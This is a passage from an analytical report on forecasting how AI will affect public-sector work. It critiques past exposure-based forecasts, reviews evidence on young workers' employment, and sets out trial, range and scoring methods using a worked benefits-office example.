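The study defines "high investment" by the time savings it assumes, rather than by a sum of money or another condition that an auditor could check. The time an average task takes falls by 20% in the low scenario, 100% in the medium one and 200% in the high one, before adjustments. If the forecast time savings never appeared, a defender of the forecast could say that investment had not been high, and no budget figure could show whether that was true.

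A fall of 200% is possible because the study measures change in an unusual way:

**percentage change = (old time − new time) ÷ average of old and new time**

On this scale, a fall of 200% means that a task has disappeared entirely, and a fall of 100% means that it takes a third of the time it used to. The figure of 200% comes from one US Army laboratory, where an automated probe tested electronic circuits 60 times as fast as people had, which is a fall of 193% by the formula.

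The simulation then reduces the assumed percentage saving for important tasks by dividing it by the task's importance, on a scale from one to six. In the high scenario, the saving for a task with an importance of 4 is 50% on the study's scale, or 40% in ordinary terms. For tasks in occupations that need social skill, creativity or dexterity, the average change is zero. These adjustments are sensible, but the high estimate still extrapolates from the success of one circuit-testing machine to form-filling across the federal government.

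Viechnicki and Eggers had better evidence for a forecast in their own data. O*NET had surveyed workers about 13,356 tasks at least twice between 2003 and 2016, on average seven years apart. Time spent on less important tasks had fallen by 1.3% and time spent on more important ones had risen by 4.6%, even though smartphones and online services spread during those years. Viechnicki and Eggers therefore needed a strong reason to expect a change as large as AI saving 28% of all working time over a similar period. They argued that the technology was changing too fast for extrapolation, and noted that experts had confidently ruled out driverless cars only 12 years earlier. That argument supports considering a wide range of scenarios, but it doesn't justify favoring the highest one.

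Federal staff numbers can't show whether the hours were saved. Deloitte's companion report, *AI-augmented government*, said that large government job losses were unlikely in the near term and that workers would turn to other activities, so a stable workforce would have been consistent with the forecast. The Trump administration's job cuts in 2025 don't confirm the forecast, since they came after the deadline and were a political decision. Testing it would have required measuring how long federal tasks took in 2017 and again in 2024.

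The ranking of jobs is easier to check, and it was half right. Viechnicki and Eggers included data entry workers, bookkeeping clerks and highway maintenance workers among the state government jobs they considered promising places to start. Their list of highly automatable federal jobs includes gardeners, painters, cemetery caretakers and several kinds of clerk. In a 2026 index covering the period from before chatbots to AI agents, highway maintenance workers are among the ten occupations whose exposure rose least. The 2017 study expected machines to take over routine work of every kind, but AI has since advanced much faster at document work than at physical work.

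### How well exposure scores rank jobs

That index comes from Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. They had three language models score American occupations at four stages of AI capability: before generative AI, with chatbots, with reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) and with agents. Average exposure rises from 12 out of 100 before generative AI to 45 with agents.

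They then compared several exposure scores with a survey from August 2025 to May 2026 that asked workers whether they used generative AI at work. Across 141 occupations, the share of workers who said they did ranged from 5% to 87%.

| Score | Correlation with reported AI use |
|---|---|
| Exposure before generative AI | −0.01 |
| Felten and colleagues' language-model score (2023) | 0.70 |
| Rise in exposure from the first stage to the last | 0.71 |
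| Eloundou and colleagues' score, with E2 in full (2023) | 0.73 |

The scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023 gave the best result of any forecast in the comparison. More than two years later, they still put occupations in roughly the order in which workers had taken up AI. The score for older AI had no relationship with AI use, so a ranking from before ChatGPT would not have helped a ministry predict which occupations would use AI most.

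A correlation of 0.73 means the exposure score accounts for about half of the variation in AI use between occupations. The correlation doesn't show that AI saved anyone time. Ranking the desk jobs within a ministry would also be a harder test than separating programmers from roofers.

Exposure scores do less well at predicting who loses work. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Frank and colleagues that compared a decade of exposure scores with each occupation's unemployment risk. No single score predicted that risk well, and some gave opposite predictions. A combination of five scores, including Frey and Osborne's and Eloundou's, explained 29.8% of the variation in risk.

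Education, skills and region explained more of the variation than the combined exposure scores did. A model with those factors and the scores explained 75.5% of the variation, and the scores added 18 percentage points of that. The other factors alone therefore explained about 57.5%, nearly twice as much as the scores alone. For a government that wants to know which staff may need help finding new work, ordinary personnel data are a better starting point than an exposure score, but adding the combined scores is useful.

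The combination gives the most weight to the most informative scores. Because it uses past unemployment data to set those weights, it will naturally fit that data better. The 29.8% therefore shows how well the scores explain past unemployment, not how well they would have forecast it. Testing their ability to forecast would require fixing the weights and applying them to later years.

### Jobs since ChatGPT

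Humlum and Vestergaard conducted an early test of generative AI's effects in Denmark by linking surveys of AI use to official records of pay and hours for workers in exposed occupations. A review by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues summarises the economic effects as negligible, at less than 1%. Danish chatbot users have reported saving 2.8% of their time, so large effects on pay or employment would have been surprising. The result counts against forecasts of mass job losses by 2025, though it covers only early chatbots.

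In the United States, by contrast, the same review reports that companies that adopted AI reduced their hiring of junior staff aged 22 to 25 by 13%. On online freelance platforms, demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20–50%. Freelance work probably reacts first because a client can stop ordering it at any time without dismissing anyone, while most government jobs are among the hardest to end.

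Dominski and colleagues have some of the most recent evidence for the whole American workforce. They compared employment in the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026, using the government's monthly survey of households, in an equation of this form:

**change in employment = b × rise in exposure + adjustments for the workforce + changes common to all occupations**

The adjustments cover age, sex, race, education and region. The value of b is the additional change in employment in an occupation whose exposure rose by an extra 12 points, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computing job.

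As a placebo test, they ran the same equation on three-year periods that began in 2018 or 2019 and ended before ChatGPT's release. Generative AI can't have affected employment in those years. If the occupations that later became exposed had already been losing workers, the equation would show those losses, and the later ones would probably have another cause.

| Workers | 2023 to 2026 | Placebo period |
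|---|---|---|
| All | −1.9% (±2.8) | +0.5% (±2.5) |
| Under 30 | −8.2% (±3.8) | −0.7% (±4.0) |
| Under 30, no degree | −9.8% (±5.1) | −1.3% (±4.4) |
| Under 30, with a degree | −2.9% (±6.8) | −1.4% (±6.1) |

The figures are approximate percentages, with 95% margins of error in brackets. Overall employment shows no clear change, but the number of young workers fell sharply. The placebo results are all close to zero, which makes it less likely that the fall just continues an older trend.

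The result for all workers is consistent with a fall in employment among younger workers. People under 30 make up about a quarter of employment, so a fall of 8% among them would lower the total by about 2%, which is almost exactly the estimate for all workers. A change that small can't be distinguished from chance, so a finance ministry that watched only total employment would have missed the fall among younger workers.

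Unemployment among young people in these occupations didn't rise. This suggests that employers recruited fewer beginners instead of dismissing the ones they had, since somebody who never got a first job in customer service doesn't count as an unemployed customer service worker. Governments may therefore see an effect in the number of new recruits before they see it in the size of the workforce. The British civil service showed no sign of a halt in recruitment in 2025, when more administrators joined than left.

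Exposure poorly predicted which occupations lost the most young workers. Exposure rose most in computing occupations, by 53 points, but they contributed only 2% of the estimated decline. Office and administrative support contributed 42%, and customer service representatives alone about a quarter. Governments employ many people in both kinds of work, but the survey covers all employers, so the result isn't specific to the public sector.

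About two-fifths of the estimate comes from occupations such as nursing, where exposure rose little and the number of young workers held steady or increased. An ageing population needs more nurses, so some of the gap between exposed and unexposed work may reflect demand for care rather than AI.

### The dispute over young workers

Several other American studies, based on payroll records, job adverts and data on recent graduates, also find that employment of young people has fallen in exposed occupations. Researchers disagree about the cause. Dominski and colleagues report that some studies date the decline to early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were about to contract. Other researchers attribute it to remote work, which may make employers less willing to train beginners. Fairlie and Wu found no rise in unemployment among recent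 American graduates up to the summer of 2026, and three studies of Nordic records found little effect on young workers.

The Nordic results deserve weight because they come from administrative records, which cover far more people than a survey. But they may also reflect different labour markets or slower adoption. The findings on American graduates conflict less than they seem to, since Dominski and colleagues find the clearest decline among young people without degrees. Much of the public debate has focused on graduates instead.

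Dominski and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation. The decline among young workers hardly changed when they adjusted for changes in how many people in each occupation worked from home. It shrank by up to half when they also adjusted for how common home working was to begin with. So remote work could explain a good part of the decline, but probably not all of it. They don't claim to have measured the causal effect of AI.

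Findings about exposure and employment can change between versions of the same study. In 2025, Dominski and Lee compared late 2022 and early 2023 with late 2024 and early 2025. According to Lund and colleagues, they found that a 10-point rise in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points, shorter working hours and a smaller share of full-time jobs. In the November 2026 version, which uses a revised exposure score and a later period, the fall in total employment is no longer distinguishable from zero, average hours are slightly longer in the more exposed occupations, and part-time work has become less common. A government that had planned around the 2025 result would have expected too large a fall in jobs and shorter hours instead of slightly longer ones.

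The date of the test matters nearly as much as the method. For workers under 30, the three-year comparison ending in the last quarter of 2025 shows a decline of 3.2%, with a margin of error that includes zero. The comparison ending one quarter later shows a decline of 8.2%, well outside the margin of error. AI agents were coming into wide use at about that time, which could explain the jump, but two quarters of data can't separate their effect from everything else that happened in early 2026. Waiting one more quarter could have changed an evaluator's conclusion about the warnings for young workers from unproven to correct.

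## Building a better forecast

Most past forecasts multiplied the size of a workforce by exposure scores. A department can do better by choosing one service, measuring how it works now, testing a tool in part of it, and publishing a forecast range to compare later with the result. This takes more effort than scoring tasks, but a department with a few analysts and a decent case-management system could do it. The benefits office is again the example, and its figures are invented unless a source is named.

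### Measuring the service before the tool arrives

The analysts first choose an outcome that claimants would notice, such as the average wait for a decision, and a second that would reveal a false improvement, such as the error rate. They treat hours saved as a step in calculating these outcomes, not as the final result.

Next they need a baseline. Case-management software usually records when a claim arrived, when someone opened it, when the office asked for more evidence and when the decision went out. The gaps between these timestamps show where claims wait, but not how long anyone worked on them. The benefits office uses 1,650,000 paid hours a year to make 50,000 decisions. That is 33 hours, or about four and a half working days, for each decision, while the claimant waits eight weeks.

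The office can estimate how the 33 hours are split between tasks by messaging randomly chosen staff at random moments to ask what they are doing, so nobody has to keep a diary or remember last week. If 600 of 2,000 answers are "reading a claim", reading takes about 30% of the time, give or take two percentage points. The economist Diane Coyle, quoted by the Bennett Institute for Public Policy (2025), argues that we need better data on time to tell whether AI saves time or imposes "a time tax".

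The baseline should also include the AI that staff already use, or its effects will be counted as the new tool's. In a 2025 survey of 1,265 civil servants by the think tank Re:State, 30% said they used AI in their work, and 59% of those at least sometimes used tools their department hadn't given them (Hill, 2026, *Why we need a Scaling State*).

### Scoring the tasks and testing a tool

Several AI models and a group of caseworkers then score each task separately with the same rubric. AI raters often disagree about the level of exposure, so the analysts should keep the highest and lowest scores as well as the average. The caseworkers can often explain a disagreement. For example, if the models rate reading claims as exposed and the caseworkers don't, the reason may be that a third of the evidence is handwritten, an explanation the office can test.

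The office can first test the tool on 200 closed claims that experts have already rechecked, counting its mistakes and timing how long caseworkers take to find them. This takes a couple of weeks and can rule out a bad tool before anyone depends on it.

The main test is a staggered rollout, in which every team gets the tool but chance decides which teams get it first. The benefits office has 100 teams of ten. Fifty start in January and the other fifty in July, so for six months the second group shows what would have happened without the tool. Choosing whole teams works better than choosing individuals because colleagues share drafts and tips. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is roughly:

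**margin = 1.96 × v × √(2 ÷ n)**

Here n is the number of teams in each group, and v is how much the teams' hours per claim vary after adjusting for their speed before the rollout. If v is 10%, the margin is about four percentage points with fifty teams in each group. With ten teams in each, it is about nine points, which is too wide to distinguish a good tool from a useless one.

The measured saving covers everyone in a team with the tool, including people who never open it, so it already accounts for incomplete adoption and time spent checking the tool's output. Because a team can save time by making worse decisions, experts who don't know which teams had the tool should also recheck a random sample of decisions from both groups of teams.

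The staff in the trial should resemble the staff in the forecast. The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* cites a study of customer support in which AI helped agents handle 14% more inquiries an hour. The gain was 34% for low-skilled agents and minimal for highly skilled ones, so a trial on new recruits could greatly overstate the saving for an experienced team.

### A range for the benefits office

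Before the rollout, the office has to rely on ranges for the four uncertain terms in the formula.

| Assumption | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed time | 30% | 75% | 2.5 |
| Time saved on exposed tasks | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Adoption rate | 40% | 80% | 2 |
| Fraction of the saving left after checking | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
| Hours saved, as a share of all hours | 1.4% | 27% | 18.75 |

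The last row comes from multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones:

**30% × 20% × 40% × 60% = 1.4%**

**75% × 50% × 80% × 90% = 27%**

The office could therefore save from 24,000 to 446,000 hours a year, or 14 to 270 posts. Both ends are very unlikely, because all four assumptions would have to be at their worst or their best together.

A simulation shows which results are more likely. A computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the four values, and repeats this thousands of times. If every value in a range is equally likely and the four are unrelated, the middle 80% of results run from about 4% to 13%, with a median of 7.6%. This range is narrower than the full range of possible results because a low value for one assumption usually comes with a middling or high value for another.

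That offsetting disappears when the assumptions share a cause. If the AI's summaries are unreliable, they save less time, staff use them less and checking takes longer. Suppose all four assumptions moved in perfect step. One time in ten, they would all be in the bottom tenth of their ranges, and the saving would be no more than 2.2%:

**34.5% × 23% × 44% × 63% = 2.2%**

The same calculation for the top tenth gives 21.9%, so the middle 80% would run from about 2% to 22%. The right range for a real office probably lies between these two versions. Some errors also offset each other. For example, staff may use a tool only for the claims it handles well, which lowers adoption but raises the saving per use.

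A simulation can't correct a wrong input range. Hill's 30% is a share of people, and the share of work done with AI must be lower, so 40% may be too high for the bottom of the adoption range. If the range started at 20%, the lowest saving would be 0.7%.

The last column of the table shows which measurement would help most. Varying either exposed time or the time saved on exposed tasks across its range makes the highest estimate two and a half times the lowest. The office can settle most of the uncertainty about exposed time by deciding what to buy. If it buys a chatbot and a program for reading claims, exposed time is 60%, and the full range of estimates narrows to 2.9–21.6%. The time saved on exposed tasks is then the most useful single quantity to measure. Adoption mattered most in the earlier example because its range there was 20% to 90%. The staggered rollout is better still, because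 it measures the combined effect of all four terms.

### Adding the slowest step

The analysts can now turn hours into waiting times. As before, the office has 8,000 undecided claims, receives 1,050 new ones a week and can decide 1,000 a week without AI. This time every claim needs a medical report, and the outside assessor can write 1,100 a week. From the first week, staff use all the time they save to work on claims.

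| Hours saved | Claims the office could decide a week | Claims it does decide | Wait after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.6 weeks |
| 4.3% | 1,045 | 1,045 | 7.9 weeks |
| 7.6% | 1,082 | 1,082 | 5.9 weeks |
| 13.2% | 1,152 | 1,100 | 4.9 weeks |

In about a third of the simulated cases, the office saves enough time to outpace the assessor, and the extra hours don't shorten the wait. Because the assessor's limit caps the best results without improving the worst, a forecast based only on the average saving would be too optimistic. It would also fail to show that paying for more medical reports becomes worthwhile only if the tool does well.

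Demand can affect the wait more than the tool does. If new claims rise by 8%, to 1,134 a week, the wait after a year is between 8.9 and 12.1 weeks for the same range of savings. The forecast needs a stated assumption about new claims, or nobody will be able to tell later whether a long wait was due to the AI or to demand.

### Starting from similar projects

Reference-class forecasting starts with how similar projects turned out, whereas the analysis so far has relied on details of the project itself. The analyst collects past projects, divides what each one achieved by what its planners had forecast, and applies those ratios to the new forecast.

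Suppose the department finds eleven earlier software projects that were meant to save staff time. Their ratios of actual to forecast savings, from worst to best, are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2. The middle ratio is 0.4. The office's median forecast of 7.6% is about 126,000 hours, so a typical result for this class of project would be about 50,000 hours. Leaving out the best and worst projects gives a range of about 13,000 to 113,000 hours.

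This correction can count the same problem twice. If the earlier planners assumed that everyone would use the software, part of the shortfall came from people not using it, which the office has already allowed for. The analysts should check what each old forecast included before applying the ratio.

Forecasts need to draw on ordinary projects as well as famous ones. Hoskins reports a cost overrun of more than 440% for the NHS National Programme for IT, an attempt to computerise patient records across England. A department that considered only cases like this would be too pessimistic about buying software, while one that considered only its suppliers' case studies would be too optimistic.

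There is only a short record of AI's own effects. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) describes a Bank of England survey in which British firms estimated that AI had raised their productivity by around 0.5% over three years. The figure covers whole firms, many of which use little AI, so it isn't a forecast for an office full of desk work. But an office that expects to save 7.6% of its hours should be able to explain why it will do so much better. Better AI could reasonably explain part of the difference, but it does less to reduce delays in buying software, connecting old systems and training staff. Older IT projects are still a reasonable reference class for those delays.

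### Publishing a range and scoring it

The published forecast should include a date, a probability and its main conditions. For the benefits office, it might read, "If new claims average 1,050 a week, there is a 90% chance that the average wait will be under eight weeks one year after the rollout." The department should publish the four input ranges with it, so that others can change them.

For almost two years, UK government departments and agencies used a claim from a 2023 Google-commissioned report that AI could add £400 billion to the economy. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Government's £400 Billion AI Boost Figure Came From a Google-Commissioned Report* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, ministers had had a lower estimate since at least November 2025. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave that estimate in a parliamentary answer about a year later. It was £55 billion to £140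 billion by 2030, with a central estimate of £120 billion, and he called it "hugely uncertain". The central estimate is £65 billion above the bottom of the range and only £20 billion below the top, so the actual gain could fall much further below it than above it. Readers can't see this from the summary of Stan's *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (2026), which gives the £120 billion by itself.

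The department should also decide in advance when to compare the forecast with the results. The Productivity Institute's *Redefining public sector productivity* describes a possible time lag between adopting a digital project and gaining from it, known as the productivity J-curve. Checking only after three months could make a useful tool look like a failure. But without fixed dates, the tool's supporters can always say that the gains are still coming. Checks after six months, one year and two years would address both problems.

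Each check should compare the separate assumptions as well as the total. Suppose the office had used the midpoints of its ranges:

**52.5% × 35% × 60% × 75% = 8.3%**

A year later it finds:

**60% × 45% × 35% × 88% = 8.3%**

The forecast total was right only because its errors happened to offset each other. The tool saved more time than expected and needed less checking, but staff used it for only 35% of the suitable work, below the bottom of the forecast range. The next forecast should revise all three figures, and managers should find out why so many staff avoid a tool that works.

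Over several forecasts, a department can score its probabilities. The usual method is the Brier score:

**score = (p − r)²**

Here p is the forecast probability, and r is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a department gives each of ten services an 80% chance of meeting its waiting-time forecast, and six of them do. Each success scores 0.04 and each failure 0.64, for an average of 0.28. Forecasting 50% for every service would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 60% would have scored 0.24, so the department scored worse because it was too confident.

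Ranges need a different score, one that penalizes width, because a department could otherwise make its range wide enough to contain almost any result. For an 80% range, a standard method adds the width of the range to ten times the distance by which the result misses it, so lower scores are better. If the office saves 3% of its hours, a forecast of 4% to 13% scores 9 for its width and 10 for missing by one point, or 19 in total. The range of 1.4% to 27% contains the result but scores 25.6. An 80% range should miss one time in five, so a single miss is little evidence of poor forecasting.

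### What the guidance asks for

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Measuring up: Evaluating claims about AI and productivity in the UK public sector*, a briefing by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies on how to judge such figures. The briefing warns that "a single productivity estimate or methodology can contribute to decisions to spend billions" (quoted in Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*).

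Parker, an associate director at the institute, lists its main findings. Few studies connect time savings to better services, and few count the cost of the technology over its lifetime. Researchers repeat weak methods, such as asking people to guess how much time they saved. Publicity favours positive results over neutral or contradictory ones. AI companies influence what researchers study, and hardly anyone returns to a pilot after it ends.

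The briefing makes four recommendations: report ranges, measure outcomes such as errors and fair access, use several methods, and treat each result as specific to its setting. Parker explains that using several methods means checking staff's own time estimates against observed work and having workers review the task scores. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* adds that the institute wants departments to build measurement into AI projects from the start. This is probably the most useful advice for departments, because they can't later measure how long claims took before the tool arrived.

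The *Digital and Data Benefits framework*, which the UK government had published a month earlier, follows some of this advice. It tells officials to find the affected jobs, identify the tasks AI could influence, estimate how long those tasks take now and value the time saved at average salaries. It also gives equations for other benefits. For example, the value of a shorter wait is the number of days saved multiplied by the daily value of the service, which is the difficult part to estimate. If getting a decision is worth £3 a day to a claimant, cutting the wait by two weeks is worth £42.

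The framework recommends testing a best, a base and a worst case. Its examples use adoption rates of 70% and 90%, and time savings per task of 15% and 30%. With these figures, the best case is about 2.6 times the worst, compared with almost 19 times for the benefits office. An adoption rate of 70% is also high for a worst case, given that 30% of civil servants said they used AI at all. Officials who copied these examples would produce a range that probably excluded the most common kind of disappointing result.

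The framework departs from the briefing's advice in two ways. It makes no recommendations on tracking benefits after a project begins, so an official could follow it fully and never learn whether the forecast was right. It also offers departments a "plug and play" program that uses a language model to score job descriptions. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that such tools spread the influence of single studies and leave AI models judging their own abilities. The program could still help departments choose tasks to test, as long as they don't treat its scores as savings in the business case.

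### New official measurements

The UK government set up the AI Economics Institute in June 2026, under the Treasury and DSIT, to study AI's effects on productivity, jobs and growth. *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026) says exposure estimates are useful for identifying where AI may affect the economy most, but a fuller picture needs evidence on actual deployment. The institute plans to produce regular indicators of AI adoption, link public and private data, study what happens to productivity after adoption, and use scenarios to test how much the results depend on the assumptions.

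Much of the new data will come from companies. More than 20, including BT and EDF, have agreed to share information about their use of AI, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). The UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026) specifies aggregated data. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to share insights about how people use their products. This information could improve estimates of adoption, but a record that someone used a chatbot to write a letter doesn't include how long the letter would have taken without it.

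The institute's priority questions concern firms, workers, trade and the wider economy, and none is specifically about public services. Its findings may help a department choose an adoption curve, but the department must still measure its own claims and waiting times. The budget plans in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) include £10 million a year for understanding how AI will reshape jobs and industry. The ONS is separately compiling figures on AI's part in the economy, which it describes in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*.

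Other work is closer to what a department needs. The UK Statistics Authority expects official surveys of the public sector to provide evidence on where AI can be used and what hinders its adoption. Its productivity review also commissioned the Alan Turing Institute to work with the Department for Transport on a method for choosing uses of generative AI and measuring their gains. The aim was a blueprint that other public bodies could follow.

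The UK government calls the AI Economics Institute the world's first government-backed institute of its kind. The planned Australian experiment and Denmark's national targets should also produce new data, but neither would show by itself whether hours saved in a particular office led to faster decisions there.

### When the tool changes during the trial

An AI tool can be out of date by the time a careful trial of it finishes. The best AI's success rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so the results of a six-month test followed by six months of analysis could describe a product that nobody uses any more.

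The staggered rollout reduces this problem because the comparison produces results from the first month, and the office can keep using the same measurements when the tool changes. It can run each new version on the same 200 closed claims within days. If the new version makes half as many mistakes, the analysts have reason to raise their estimate of the saving before the next full comparison. Some new models have done worse than their predecessors on office tasks, so the analysts shouldn't assume that a new version is better.

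Some of a trial's findings also remain useful after the tool is replaced. The assessor's limit of 1,100 reports, the rules on who may decide a claim and the time staff need to learn new software don't change with each release. The estimate of time saved will still go out of date, and in a forecast several years ahead the trial result may be closer to the bottom of the range than the middle.

### Using a range in a budget

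Finance officials may object that they can't put a range in a budget. They do need one figure, but they can choose it from the range according to what a mistake would cost. Suppose that each hour the office has promised and fails to save costs three times as much as an hour it saves without having planned to, because the shortfall means agency staff or longer waits. The best figure for the budget is then the one with this chance of falling short:

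**1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%**

In the simulation that treats the assumptions as unrelated, a quarter of the results fall below about 5.6%, which is 93,000 hours or 56 posts. The finance ministry could plan on the equivalent of 56 posts and decide what to do with any further saving once it has been measured in the rollout. If the ministry had only the median of 7.6%, it would plan on 76 posts and have an even chance of a shortfall. The 56 posts represent hours saved, so the office would have to work out separately how many it could turn into budget savings.

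### What exposure scores can still do

Exposure scores are often the first evidence a department has, and they may be the only evidence specific to AI until someone builds the software. Even without an AI tool, the department can time its current work, look up similar projects and find the slowest step in its process.

At that stage, the scores help the department decide which tasks to time and test first. The department can also use them to quickly check claims of large savings. If at most 75% of the benefits office's time is exposed and AI halves the time spent on those tasks, the office can't save more than 37.5% of its time, even if everyone uses the tool and nobody checks its work. A supplier who promises 50% would have to show that AI cuts the time spent on exposed tasks by at least two-thirds. Mouchel and colleagues recommend that anyone using an exposure index for policy state the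 choices behind it, report the results under alternative choices and re-estimate it as AI changes.

Once the office has trial results, it can combine them with the earlier forecast instead of discarding either. A simple method weights each estimate by 1 ÷ s², where s is its standard error, a measure of how far off it is likely to be. Suppose the exposure-based forecast is 8.3% with a standard error of 3.5 points, and the rollout finds a saving of 5% with a standard error of 2 points:

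**(8.3 ÷ 3.5² + 5 ÷ 2²) ÷ (1 ÷ 3.5² + 1 ÷ 2²) = 5.8%**

The exposure-based forecast gets about a quarter of the weight and the trial gets the rest. The combined estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, slightly lower than that of the trial alone. If the exposure scores were biased, as past forecasts suggest they may be, the forecast would have a larger true standard error and should get less weight. A second trial would also reduce its weight. For software that the office hasn't tried, such as a program for deciding claims, the trial of the reading program provides only indirect evidence, so the analysts would again have to start with the exposure scores.
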